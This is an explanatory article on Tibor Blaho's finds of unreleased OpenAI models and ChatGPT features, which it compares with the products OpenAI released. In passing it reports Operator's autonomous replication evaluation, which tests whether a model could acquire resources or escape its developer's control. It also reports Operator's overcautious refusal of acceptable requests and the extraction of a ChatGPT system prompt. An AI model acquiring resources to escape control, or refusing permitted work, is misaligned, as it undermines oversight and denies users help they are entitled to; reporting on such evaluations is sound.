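# Tibor Blaho's findings of unreleased OpenAI models and ChatGPT features, compared with what OpenAI released

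## Who Tibor Blaho is and how unreleased features become visible

Tibor Blaho is a software developer in Vienna who looks for unreleased products in OpenAI's public software and websites. He posts his findings on X as @btibor91. His posts have covered new AI models, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, advertising, group chats and many smaller changes to ChatGPT's interface. Technology news sites often base articles on his posts before OpenAI has announced anything.

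Blaho usually posts references to unreleased models or features that appear in the text, code, images or hidden settings of public software and websites. A reference might be the label of a button that nobody can press yet, or a picture for a model that has no page of its own.

Blaho's own profile page lists his employer as LinkResearchTools GmbH, whose software analyzes the links leading to a website and helps companies rank higher in Google. The page also lists AIPRM among his projects, with the date 2023. AIPRM is a tool for managing prompts, the written instructions people give to an AI system, and includes a library of ready-made ones for ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. Some press reports mention only AIPRM. Times of Ahmedabad (2025), for example, calls him an AI engineer there. The two descriptions do not conflict, since Christoph C. Cemper,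 the subject of a short profile in Startups Magazine, founded both companies.

The Decoder's *OpenAI has new features in the pipeline for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3* describes Blaho as a developer of ChatGPT plugins, which are add-ons to the chatbot. That work gives him good reason to watch ChatGPT for changes, but his profile page does not mention his searches for unreleased features, and it is unclear whether they are part of his job.

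### How unreleased code reaches the public

Software companies often ship the code for a feature well before they let anyone use it. Hodgson (2017) explains why in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*. Several teams usually work on the same code, and a large change can take one of them weeks. The team could keep its unfinished work in a separate copy, but a copy kept separate for that long is hard to merge back. So the programmers add the new code to the shared version straight away, behind a switch called a feature flag. While the flag is off, the program runs the old code, and the new code is included but doesn't run.

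In simplified form, the code for a new button might look like this (the feature is invented):

```
if (featureIsEnabled("shopping-list")) {
  showButton("Save to shopping list");
}
```

When the program reaches the first line, it checks a configuration to see whether the feature is on. The company can often change that configuration without releasing a new version. But everyone who downloads the program receives all three lines, including the name of the flag and the label of the button, even if the button never appears.

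Programmers call a stored piece of text like that label a string. Companies commonly compress their code before publishing it, which replaces the names of variables and functions with meaningless letters. The strings stay readable because the program has to display them word for word, which makes them very useful to anyone reading other people's software.

The check can also give different users different results. Hodgson describes a team that switches a feature on first for its own staff, then for a random 1% of users, and then for everyone if nothing goes wrong. A feature can therefore work normally for some people while everyone else has only its inactive code.

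OpenAI uses the same technique. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which supplies feature flags and tools for comparing versions of a product. It wrote that Statsig had "already played a central role" in how OpenAI shipped products. A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, lists ChatGPT and the coding product Codex among the teams that rely on Statsig to introduce new capabilities and to roll changes forward or back.

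Reading the delivered files takes some skill but no special access. A browser has to download a web app's code to run it, and the browser's built-in developer tools can display that code. An Android app arrives as a single package, known as an APK, and taking one apart to examine its code and components is called an APK teardown. MSPoweruser's *Androids might soon have a ChatGPT digital assistant* explains the practice with an example from ChatGPT. Comparing a new version with the previous one shows what OpenAI has added. Many of Blaho's posts give the name or number of a version, followed by a list of what is new in it. He sometimes posts very soon after a new version appears. In one post from the spring of 2025, which Times of Ahmedabad reproduces, he described a version of the web app that OpenAI had deployed "just now (after midnight San Francisco time)".

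Outsiders can sometimes also make a hidden feature appear. If the app on the user's device controls whether a screen is shown, a person can alter the app to show it. Android Authority, a news site about Android, did this in 2026, manually enabling unreleased features in version 1.2026.146 of the ChatGPT app. However, a hidden screen may open and then do nothing, because the AI models and much of the rest of ChatGPT run on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can't read or switch on anything.

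### Where the traces lay

Blaho finds traces of unreleased features mainly in four places. One is the ChatGPT web app, where the traces are often single strings of text. On January 17, 2026, he posted several changes to the app, including the line "Create tasks with file uploads and track their progress in Salute", SQ Magazine reported. Salute appears to be an internal codename for an unreleased product. A reader can tell from the string that users would attach files to a task and follow its progress, but not what Salute is.

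Other web app posts include pictures of the interface. BGR's *ChatGPT Group Chat Feature Leaked* reproduces screenshots from November 10, 2025 in which group chats are already switched on, with a "Start a group chat" button and a new sidebar section. Screenshots like these show much more than a string does. For example, these showed how a person would join a chat and that the host could set ChatGPT to reply only when someone mentioned it.

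The Android traces tend to come from beta versions, which OpenAI offers to testers before the general update. On October 1, 2025, Blaho reported that version 1.2025.273 beta contained references to "Direct Messages", codenamed Calpico. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you DM others using the Android app* (2025) reproduces his post.

In January 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI may be able to control your PC for you soon* reported that he had found hidden options in the macOS app for keyboard shortcuts to start and stop Operator, an OpenAI agent that was then unreleased.

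Unreleased material on OpenAI's websites can become visible without feature flags. A company preparing an announcement may put pages and images on its servers before linking to them, and someone who knows where to look can open them early. Blaho's finds of this kind include artwork for the model GPT-4.1 and tables of test results for Operator. Such material can be more informative than anything in an app, since it may contain performance figures as well as labels, but it can also be a draft. BGR's *ChatGPT’s AI-powered Operator agents may be released sooner than you think* (2025) warned that the tables were not official and might not be accurate.

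### What a trace can establish

A genuine trace is good evidence that someone at OpenAI prepared something, since a person wrote the label, drew the picture or built the screen. Often the trace also shows what the feature was called and what it was meant to do at the time.

It is much weaker evidence that the feature will ship. Hodgson describes the flags that hide unfinished work as a way to send out "latent code which may never be turned on". Android Authority similarly warns that the features its teardowns predict may not reach a public release. OpenAI may also change a feature after somebody spots it but before releasing it.

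The timing is also uncertain. According to Hodgson, a flag that hides unfinished work should generally last no more than a week or two, but flags that product managers control may need to stay longer. A company may also finish and test a feature, then hold it back to coincide with a marketing campaign. The same hidden button could therefore belong to a rough draft or to a finished product awaiting release, and the string alone doesn't show which.

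Some flags are unrelated to a coming release. Companies use some of them to run experiments, in which one group of users gets a new version and a comparable group keeps the old one. If the new version does worse, the company can drop it, so a trace of a feature can be accurate even if the feature never becomes a product. Other flags limit a feature to paying customers and can stay in place for years. To someone without a subscription, that feature may look unreleased.

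It is also easy to read too much into the wording of an unreleased feature. Blaho once found a new menu for choosing a model in a preview version of ChatGPT, which mentioned a possible message limit. At the time, OpenAI set a fixed limit of 40 GPT-4 messages every three hours. The Decoder suggested that the limit might be going away, but the new wording would have fit a limit that varied with demand just as well. The Decoder added that OpenAI might only be testing the features Blaho had found, although it thought this unlikely.

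Strings also don't show how well a feature works, because the label for an agent is the same whether the agent succeeds at nine tasks in ten or one in ten.

### First finds, corroborations and relays

Not all of Blaho's posts contain discoveries, so counting every post as one would exaggerate his record. A first find is a trace that he published first, as far as dated sources show. That qualification is needed because anyone can open the same files on the same day. In late November 2025, version 1.2025.329 of the Android beta contained references to an "ads feature", "bazaar content", a "search ad" and a "search ads carousel". AdNews' *ChatGPT testing advertising* (2025) credits these to Blaho, while MarTech's *Android code reveals OpenAI’s plans as user reports first ChatGPT ad* credits the same four strings to TestingCatalog, which also reports on unreleased features. Blaho and TestingCatalog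 may well have found them independently, and it is unclear who was first without the times of their posts.

A corroboration is a trace that supports something the press has already reported or other users have already seen. The GPT-4.1 artwork is one, since Blaho posted it on April 11, 2025, the day after The Verge had named the model. Blaho himself linked the artwork to that report, writing that he had not seen the name "mentioned anywhere else yet". The artwork strengthened the report because it was a file on OpenAI's own site, whereas readers had to take The Verge's reporting on trust.

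In the remaining posts, Blaho passes on press reports or official statements without adding findings of his own. He regularly summarizes articles from The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. In the summer of 2025, he also shared a screenshot of a public post in which Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company would release GPT-5 soon. BGR's *ChatGPT's Next Big Upgrade Is Coming Soon* mentions that screenshot just before describing Blaho as someone who routinely discovers information about unreleased models, so a reader could easily mistake Wei's announcement for one of Blaho's discoveries.

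### Whether these are leaks

The press often calls Blaho's posts leaks. In a January 2025 article on Operator, BGR wrote that he had a reputation for leaking upcoming AI products, citing the news site TechCrunch. BGR also used the word in the headline of a later article on group chats. AdNews calls him a "reverse engineer", someone who takes a finished product apart to work out how it was made.

The second description is more accurate. A leak usually means that someone with privileged access has passed on confidential information. Blaho is not known to have a source inside OpenAI, and he reads files that the company sends to its users or places on public servers. His findings are leaks only in the looser sense that OpenAI probably did not want people to learn of the features this way. The unpublished website material comes closest to the usual meaning because OpenAI had not yet shown it to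 anyone, but no insider handed it over.

Readers can check a string that Blaho finds in a numbered version of an app by obtaining that version, whereas with an anonymous source they must rely on the journalist's judgment. Few news sites do this check. In its article on the advertising strings, *ChatGPT may not stay ad-free for much longer* (2025), Android Authority said that it had not independently verified the screenshot. When it covered direct messages, however, the site took apart the latest beta itself and confirmed that the feature was in the code. It found screens for sharing a response or a whole chat and for blocking another user, though none of it worked yet.

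Press descriptions of his reliability are favorable but imprecise. Tom's Guide called him "rather accurate at AI product leaks". The Decoder cited two earlier findings that had proved right, ChatGPT's memory feature and the ability to connect GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build) with one another. Neither article quotes OpenAI on his posts or counts the features he found that OpenAI never released.

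## Scheduled Tasks and the Operator agent

In January 2025, OpenAI released two products that outsiders had already found in its software. Tasks lets ChatGPT carry out a request at a time the user chooses. Operator was an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. Blaho posted about both, but his posts about Operator are much better documented than those about Tasks.

### Tasks

Nobody appears to have preserved the date or wording of Blaho's post about Tasks. The main evidence for the post is a remark by the X user @kimmonismus about "the 'Tasks' function found by Tibor", which VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s agentic era begins with ChatGPT Tasks* quoted when the feature launched. VentureBeat also wrote that some users had seen ChatGPT offer scheduled tasks as early as December 2024.

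On December 18, 2024, during OpenAI's series of product launches called the 12 Days of OpenAI, the news site TestingCatalog posted that OpenAI was polishing a feature called Tasks and that there was "a big chance" of an announcement that day. TestingCatalog had found the codename Jawbone and code that let users schedule a task up to two years ahead. It expected users to create tasks by asking ChatGPT, and to view, pause, edit and delete them on a separate screen. The date of Blaho's post is unknown, so Tasks can't count as a first find for him.

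Dyos (2025) reported in *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* that OpenAI launched Tasks on January 14, 2025. The launch came 27 days after TestingCatalog's post, and the feature was a beta for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers.

The codename "jawbone" was right. A launch-day thread on OpenAI's community forum, *New Feature "Tasks" (Beta) rolling out*, includes a ChatGPT web address ending in "gpt-4o-jawbone". A copy of the feature's instructions on PromptHub, a prompt-sharing site, also contains the term "jawbone_id".

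TestingCatalog had also written that a "new model tool" would handle the scheduling. A tool in this sense is a function that an AI model can call while it answers. The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its instructions for the feature, which describe a tool called "automations". As Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, shows, the model turns the user's request into a title, a prompt and a schedule. It writes the schedule in the format that calendar programs use. For "every morning", the instructions give this example:

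```
BEGIN:VEVENT
RRULE:FREQ=DAILY;BYHOUR=9;BYMINUTE=0;BYSECOND=0
END:VEVENT
```

ChatGPT would receive the stored prompt at nine each day, as if the user had just typed it. Willison tried a reminder, and it arrived by email.

TestingCatalog was wrong about the release month. According to Beebom's *You Can Now Schedule Tasks and Set Reminders on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had planned to release Tasks in December but held it back at the last moment because of "some issues". Beebom gives no source, though a last-minute delay would explain why some users saw the feature early.

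The two-year limit remains unconfirmed. The instructions that Willison published do not mention it and would allow a date two years ahead, but OpenAI could have enforced a limit elsewhere in its software. The Verge's *ChatGPT can now handle reminders and to-dos* and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Can Now Schedule Tasks in Advance* both reported a maximum of 10 tasks, a limit that TestingCatalog had not mentioned. Beebom added that tasks did not support file uploads, voice chats or custom GPTs.

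By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers could also set a task to start when an email or Slack message arrived, and free users could keep three tasks active.

### Operator

The name Operator was public two months before Blaho found it in OpenAI's software. On November 14, 2024, TechCentral published *OpenAI nears launch of Operator, an AI agent to automate user tasks*, an agency report that OpenAI had told its staff to expect a research preview in January. OpenAI uses the term "research preview" for an early release to a limited group of users. The Verge credits the January date to Bloomberg, and The Information repeated the date in early January.

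Blaho's first post on Operator in January 2025, dated the 19th, named the hidden keyboard shortcuts in ChatGPT's macOS app, "Toggle Operator" and "Force Quit Operator". TechRadar's *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon* reproduces the post, which begins with the word "Confirmed". The post corroborated press reports that had already given the product's name and likely release month, and it added evidence that OpenAI was preparing controls for Operator in the Mac app.

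On January 20, Blaho posted that he had found references on OpenAI's website to three unpublished tables: an "Operator System Card Table", an "Operator Research Eval Table" and an "Operator Refusal Rate Table". In a system card, OpenAI describes a model's risks and safety tests. Blaho included a preview of the tables and appears to have been the first to find them, as no earlier publication is known.

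OpenAI launched Operator on January 23, four days after Blaho reported the shortcuts and three days after he reported the tables. At first, only US subscribers to the Pro plan could use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). BGR had correctly concluded from the app and the website that a release might be imminent.

### The tables, number by number

Dataconomy's *OpenAI Operator might take over your PC soon* (2025) described the results in the leaked tables two days before the launch. On launch day, OpenAI published its own figures in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which covers CUA, the model behind Operator, and *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers safety.

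| Test | Dataconomy, January 21 | OpenAI, January 23 | Human score from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% (humans 72.4%) | 38.1% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Below humans | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Above humans | 87.0% | None |
| Sign up with a cloud provider and start a virtual machine | 60% | 60% | None |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 10% | None |

Every percentage Dataconomy reported exactly matches the published one. These figures were already final by January 20, despite BGR's caution about the tables.

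The first three tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a whole computer running Ubuntu, Windows or macOS. WebArena uses offline imitations of websites such as shops and forums. WebVoyager uses live sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. OpenAI describes most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple.

CUA takes all three tests in the same way. It receives a screenshot, reasons about what to do next, and clicks, scrolls or types with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It repeats this with a new screenshot until it judges the task complete or needs the user. On OSWorld, its score rose when OpenAI allowed it more steps, so the 38.1% partly reflects the step limit.

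Dataconomy's claim that the agent outperformed humans on WebVoyager is the only one that doesn't hold up, because OpenAI's published table has no human score for that benchmark. The draft may have contained a figure that OpenAI later removed, or Dataconomy may have misread a column. The published table lists 87.0% for both CUA and the best earlier web-browsing agent, so CUA only equaled the record on this benchmark.

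Blaho's post mentioned comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could also use a computer, and with Google's agent Mariner. The table OpenAI published labels the competitors' columns "Previous SOTA" (state of the art) without naming anyone, but a chart of the OSWorld results names Claude.

### What the virtual machine and Bitcoin tests measured

OpenAI did not intend the last two tasks in the table to measure everyday reliability. Dataconomy presented the results as a sign of unreliability, writing that Operator "appears to struggle with tasks typically easy for humans", which is a natural way to read a 10% success rate.

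Both belong to what OpenAI calls an autonomous replication evaluation, which tests how well a model can acquire resources. This is part of a wider assessment of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself, or obtain money and computing power. A high score would have indicated greater risk. OpenAI rated Operator's risk in this category "Low", the lowest of its four levels.

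The evaluation has a few main tasks, along with smaller "canary" tasks that each cover one step of a main task. Creating a Bitcoin wallet is a canary for a main task in which the model tries to make a profit by setting up a service that gives others access to OpenAI's models. Operator never completed that main task. OpenAI added the virtual machine task to suit an agent with a browser. The table describes it as registering with a cloud provider and starting a machine with an A100, a powerful AI chip, but the accompanying text describes a task that ends at the last step of the payment process on a site that rents out such chips. These appear to be the same task, in which case Operator may not have had to start the machine.

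OpenAI ran each task only 10 times, so the model succeeded six times on the virtual machine task and once on the wallet task. When OpenAI repeated the tests with more detailed prompts that helped the model work around its weaknesses, the virtual machine score rose to 80% and the wallet score to 30%. GPT-4o, the older model that OpenAI built Operator on, created a wallet 86% of the time.

The gap between 10% and 86% came from how Operator copied long codes. It worked from screenshots and almost always read a code off the screen and typed it out, when it could have used copy and paste. Wallet addresses look like random characters, and it often got some of them wrong. The same weakness would matter to an ordinary user with a long reference number to copy, so the result bears on reliability, but only for this kind of work.

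OpenAI published better evidence on everyday use from a small set of trials, in which CUA attempted each task 10 times. It succeeded every time at entering a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist and at making a Spotify playlist, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. When searching for a concert hall in London, it succeeded eight times with a prompt that explained how to use the site's filters and three times without those hints.

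The Operator System Card describes a test OpenAI ran before adding any safeguards, using 100 prompts similar to what it expected people to ask for. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having the model ask for confirmation before important actions reduced the risk of such errors by about 90%.

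### The safety table

The leaked material also included safety results. Dataconomy's *Fuite : l'opérateur d'OpenAI pourrait bientôt prendre le contrôle de votre PC* (2025), the French version of its article, reported that Operator did well at resisting attempts to make it carry out illicit activities or search for sensitive personal data. The system card supports this. Operator responded safely in 97% of the tests involving illicit activities, 100% of those involving sensitive personal data, and 97% of those involving prohibited financial activities.

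TechRadar misread the table's title, suggesting that Operator might fail at its tasks often enough to need a "refusal rate". In AI safety, a refusal rate is how often a model declines requests, and developers want it to be high for harmful ones.

Operator also refused too many acceptable requests. On OpenAI's standard test for this, it scored 55% and GPT-4o scored 90%, where a higher score means fewer wrongful refusals. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

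### A remote browser instead of the user's PC

The coverage differed most from the product on what Operator controlled. Tom's Guide expected it to work on the user's own system, for example by setting up a spreadsheet, and worried that Windows users would have to wait because the shortcuts were in the Mac app. It said it was guessing based on similar tools from companies such as Anthropic. Dataconomy also wrote in its headline that Operator would take over the reader's PC.

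The Operator that OpenAI released used its own remote browser. Users opened operator.chatgpt.com, described a task and watched the agent work. They could take control of the browser at any point, and Operator prompted them to do so for logins and payment details. It could not access the files or programs on their computers, and because it was a website, it did not depend on the Mac app.

Blaho's post had not said otherwise. A shortcut called "Toggle Operator" shows that OpenAI wanted Mac users to be able to switch something on and off, and the press inferred the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent Operator this week* gave a better description before the launch, saying that a small screen inside the chatbot would show a browser window and the agent's actions in real time.

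The OSWorld score may have added to the confusion, because it measures control of a whole computer. CUA could do that to some extent, and OpenAI ran its autonomy tests on a macOS desktop, but the public could use it only in Operator's browser. On March 11, 2025, OpenAI made the model available to selected developers, who could use it outside a browser. OpenAI cautioned them that the model, with a score of 38.1% on OSWorld, was "not yet highly reliable" for automating tasks on an operating system, and recommended human oversight.

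### What became of the Mac shortcuts

Operator lasted about six months as a separate product. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that the Operator site would close in the following weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes the new agent as a combination of Operator's ability to use websites, the research abilities of ChatGPT's deep research tool, and ChatGPT's conversational skill. Like Operator, the agent worked on "its own computer" rather than the user's.

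The agent reached the Mac app about a week later. According to TechRadar's *Your Mac just got smarter*, Plus subscribers could choose Agent from a toolbar under the prompt box. A successor to Operator had arrived in the app where Blaho found the shortcuts, roughly six months after his post.

However, a toolbar option differs from a keyboard shortcut. The Mac app does have shortcuts of the kind he found, such as Option + Space, which opens a small companion window, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes*. It is unclear whether "Toggle Operator" and "Force Quit Operator" ever reached users. OpenAI may have dropped them when it decided to launch on the web, or kept them for a desktop version that it never released under that name.

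In 2026, OpenAI brought agents to the desktop on a larger scale with ChatGPT Work, a tool for longer tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* describes it as the biggest step in a plan to combine ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Atlas browser in one desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* presents it as a product for web, mobile and desktop. On the web and phones, it still uses a remote browser. Since August 2026, that browser has been able to work on some sites that require the user to sign in.

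### Caterpillar and deep research

Blaho also found signs of something called Caterpillar, a codename that has never been matched with certainty to a product. The Verge reported the find on January 14, 2025, in its article on Tasks. Caterpillar could apparently work with Tasks and let ChatGPT search for specific information, analyze problems, summarize data, navigate websites and open documents. The user would get a notification when it had finished. VentureBeat attributes a very similar list of abilities to TestingCatalog, as a theory about what Tasks might eventually do, so Blaho may not have been the only one to notice it.

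OpenAI launched deep research on February 2, 2025, 19 days after The Verge's article. Deep research searches the web, analyzes what it finds and writes a report, which covers much of the list. The link between the two names is an inference from this overlap and the timing, as no known source connects them.

There are also reasons to doubt it. The connection with Tasks featured prominently in the description, but deep research came out as a separate tool that didn't need a schedule. Navigating websites sounds at least as much like Operator, which launched nine days after the article. ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with deep research, arguably fits the list best, but it came out 184 days after the article, and by then OpenAI could have reworked or abandoned Caterpillar. Anyone could confirm the match for Jawbone because the codename was still in a web address and in the tool's instructions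 after the launch, but nothing comparable has turned up for Caterpillar.

A later find by Blaho raises the same difficulty. Geekflare's *ChatGPT Testing New Assistant Features* reports that he found two more internal names, "Tatertot" and "n7jupd", in the ChatGPT web app. Both seemed to belong to a set of tools like Operator. The strings for n7jupd included "Describe a task" and "Checking available APIs" (an API lets one program use another). These would suit an agent that calls other services directly as well as clicking through their websites. ChatGPT agent is a plausible match, but the article is undated and the strings don't name a product.

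## Names of unreleased models

Model names are easier to check than codenames such as Caterpillar or Tatertot, because readers can compare them with the names OpenAI announces. Blaho's best-documented finds of model names date from February to April 2025. OpenAI released each of those models within a week of his post, but most of the names were already public when he posted.

On May 13, 2024, Blaho posted an image for GPT-4o from OpenAI's server. OpenAI launched the model the same day, so his post gave readers at most a few hours' notice. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's main general-purpose model.

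### GPT-4.5

On February 26, 2025, Blaho posted a string about GPT-4.5 from version 1.2025.056 of ChatGPT's Android beta. Other users had already seen the text on their phones. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that day that several people had received a notification headed "Try the GPT-4.5 Research Preview", with the second line "Pro users now have access to our newest, largest model", and credited the X user @DylanNeve10. Techzine's *GPT-4.5 release for ChatGPT appears imminent* says OpenAI had apparently sent the notification by mistake, since pressing it did nothing. The article credits Blaho only with finding changes to the web interface around the same time.

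Two weeks earlier, on February 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that GPT-4.5 would be the company's next model. Blaho's post therefore corroborated the name, and the notification added two new details, the "research preview" label and the first group of users.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on February 27, one day after Blaho's post, and both details were right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) states that Pro subscribers could use the research preview immediately, while Plus and Team subscribers would start to get it the following week. The notification corrected TestingCatalog's earlier expectation that Plus and Pro users would get it at the same time. The notification was less help with the date. TestingCatalog had heard rumors of a release that week and others of a wait of more than two weeks, and thought it would probably take "a little bit longer".

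Techzine suggested that GPT-4.5 might succeed GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote at the launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o because it was too expensive to run.

Techzine also recalled that ChatGPT had appeared to call itself GPT-4.5 in late 2023, more than a year before the release. Chatbots can make up model names, so this was poor evidence that the model existed. The 2025 notification was much better evidence because OpenAI had put it in the app.

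### o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high

On April 10, 2025, Blaho posted that a new version of the ChatGPT web app contained the names "o4-mini", "o4-mini-high" and "o3". TestingCatalog (2025) confirmed the find. The names belong to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. "Mini" means a smaller model, and "high" means the model is set to put more effort into reasoning.

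Most of this was already public. OpenAI had shown o3 in December 2024, at the end of the 12 Days of OpenAI, but had offered it only for safety testing, as Quartz reported. A version of o3 had powered deep research since February 2025. According to Wikipedia, Altman said on April 4 that o3 and o4-mini would come out "probably in a couple of weeks".

Blaho's post was still informative about OpenAI's plans, which had recently changed. In the February 12 roadmap, which the website LifeArchitect reproduces in *GPT-5*, Altman had described GPT-5 as a system that would include o3. By April, OpenAI had decided to release o3 first, and the strings showed that it had begun to prepare ChatGPT for the release. They also revealed the name o4-mini-high, although anyone familiar with the existing o3-mini-high could have predicted it.

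OpenAI released all three on April 16, six days after the post, under the names Blaho had found. MacRumors' *OpenAI Releases Smarter AI Models* reported that Plus, Pro and Team subscribers got them that day in place of o1, o3-mini and o3-mini-high. Free users could try o4-mini by choosing "Think" before sending a question.

Both o3 and o4-mini could use images in their reasoning, which their names had not indicated. They could also use all of ChatGPT's tools, including web search and image generation. TestingCatalog had warned that o4-mini might have limitations compared with larger models, noting that o3-mini could not process images.

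### GPT-4.1

The Verge named GPT-4.1 before Blaho found evidence of it. On April 11, 2025, he posted artwork for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 that OpenAI had prepared for model pages on its API Platform, the website where developers get access to its models. He called the artwork "undeniable confirmation" of The Verge's report.

The Verge's report came before Blaho's post, which refers to the article "from The Verge yesterday". The post is dated April 11, but Times of Ahmedabad, which reproduces it, dates the report to that same day, a Friday. The Verge also gave more information than the artwork did, describing GPT-4.1 as a revamped GPT-4o and saying that smaller versions called mini and nano would accompany it.

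OpenAI released all three versions on April 14, three days after Blaho's post. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* stated that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API and that ChatGPT users would get many of the improvements through updates to GPT-4o.

The artwork's location on the developer site fits that plan, but it could not have shown that OpenAI would keep GPT-4.1 out of ChatGPT. OpenAI had prepared similar artwork for o3 and o4-mini, which came to ChatGPT two days after GPT-4.1's release. GPT-4.1's absence from Blaho's April 10 list of new names in the web app was a better clue. But OpenAI changed its mind and added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, so even that clue would soon have misled readers.

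### Who found the GPT-5 trace

The name "gpt-5-reasoning-alpha-2025-07-13" became public on July 19, 2025, but it is doubtful that Blaho found it. BGR credits him with the discovery. It reports that he shared Alexander Wei's statement that GPT-5 was coming soon and, a few hours later, found evidence that someone was testing the model. BGR does not quote his post about the model or explain where the name appeared.

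TestingCatalog (2025) reported that the name appeared in a code change to the Biosec Benchmark, a public project that tests how well AI models can identify and counter threats from laboratory-made viruses. In its July 19 post, it credited a different finder, the X user @swishfever.

TestingCatalog's account is more convincing because it is more specific. Blaho may have passed on the discovery or examined the code himself. BGR gives the name with "openai/" in front, which TestingCatalog's version lacks. Testing software often uses such a prefix to identify the company whose model it should call, so the longer version could have come straight from the code or from another person's screenshot. This evidence doesn't establish that Blaho found the trace first. His relay of Wei's statement is the only GPT-5 post from that weekend that can be confidently attributed to him.

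This trace came from a project that tests the model, while those of GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-4.1 came from OpenAI's apps or websites. A model's name can become public this way even if OpenAI has removed every mention of it from its own software.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 19 days after the name appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the request. OpenAI released the reasoning model as "GPT-5 thinking", dropping the word "reasoning" from the name. The trace probably referred to an early version of that model, and it contained no sign of the router. BGR expected GPT-5 to determine automatically when to reason, but based this on Altman's earlier statements.

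### From GPT-5.1 to the GPT-6 series

No dated source credits Blaho with finding the name of any later model. He may well have posted some, since the press reports only a fraction of his posts on X. Someone else made the best-documented find from this period.

On November 7, 2025, the X user @scaling01 posted the names GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Reasoning and GPT-5.1 Pro, along with OpenAI's short descriptions of them. TestingCatalog's *You can now test upcoming GPT-5.1 on OpenRouter* (2025) reported that the names and descriptions came from settings that companies use to control their employees' access to models. The code also listed November 24 as the date of general availability.

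OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on November 12, five days after the post and 12 days before the date in the code. The date may still have been right. TestingCatalog thought it probably applied to business accounts and that individual subscribers might get the models within a week, which they did. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) lists two models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. As with GPT-5, "Reasoning" in the code became "Thinking" in the product. OpenAI seems to have kept the older word internally after choosing a different one for the public.

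Outsiders could sometimes use a model before they knew its name. On November 6, a model called Polaris Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, with no indication of who made it. Sam Paech ran it through a set of writing tests, found that its writing was closest to GPT-5's, and concluded that it was probably GPT-5.1. Testing a model can reveal something about its abilities, which a name cannot, but identifying it this way is less certain because two companies' models may write alike.

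OpenAI named two of its GPT-6 models Astra and Sol. Unlike "mini" and "high", these words do not describe a model's size or effort, so readers would have learned less from a string containing only "Astra" than from one containing "o4-mini-high". The order of release also changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced that a limited number of organizations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

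### Names that never shipped

Some model names changed or disappeared before release. OpenAI went straight from o1 to o3, which Altman explained as a courtesy to Telefónica, the Spanish company that owns the O2 phone brand.

Altman's roadmap post used Orion as the internal name for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI had first intended the model to be GPT-5, according to a report by The Information quoted in Wikipedia's *GPT-5*. The company chose the lower number after failing to produce a good enough model. A mention of "GPT-5" found in OpenAI's software in 2024 could therefore have been genuine but referred to a different model from the one OpenAI launched as GPT-5 in August 2025.

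The name o4-mini implied that a full-size o4 existed or was on the way. When GPT-5 became the default in ChatGPT, OpenAI's list of the models it replaced included o3 and o4-mini but not o4. Another name, "o3-alpha-responses-2025-07-17", appeared on a public site for comparing models in July 2025. TestingCatalog wrote that this model could build complex web apps, such as Minecraft clones, in a single step, but could not tell whether it was related to GPT-5. No known OpenAI product has used that name.

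OpenAI may never have planned a GPT-5.1 Mini. In October 2025, the name appeared in a test file in a public code library that OpenAI maintains for developers. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI might be testing GPT-5.1 Mini upgrade for ChatGPT* (2025) linked it to a model the site had previously seen as "Mini Scout", but added that OpenAI had since overwritten the change. The site could not rule out that the name was a "hallucination", invented by an AI system while writing the code. AI-written code is a newer reason for caution about such traces, since a person at OpenAI may not have written every string.

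The most significant model missing from Blaho's known posts is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its sibling, GPT-6.1 Sol, did become available, and Willison (2026) tested it and later used GPT-6.2 Astra. A trace of GPT-6.1 Astra found in the summer of 2026 would have been accurate evidence of a planned release that never took place.

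### What readers can learn from a name

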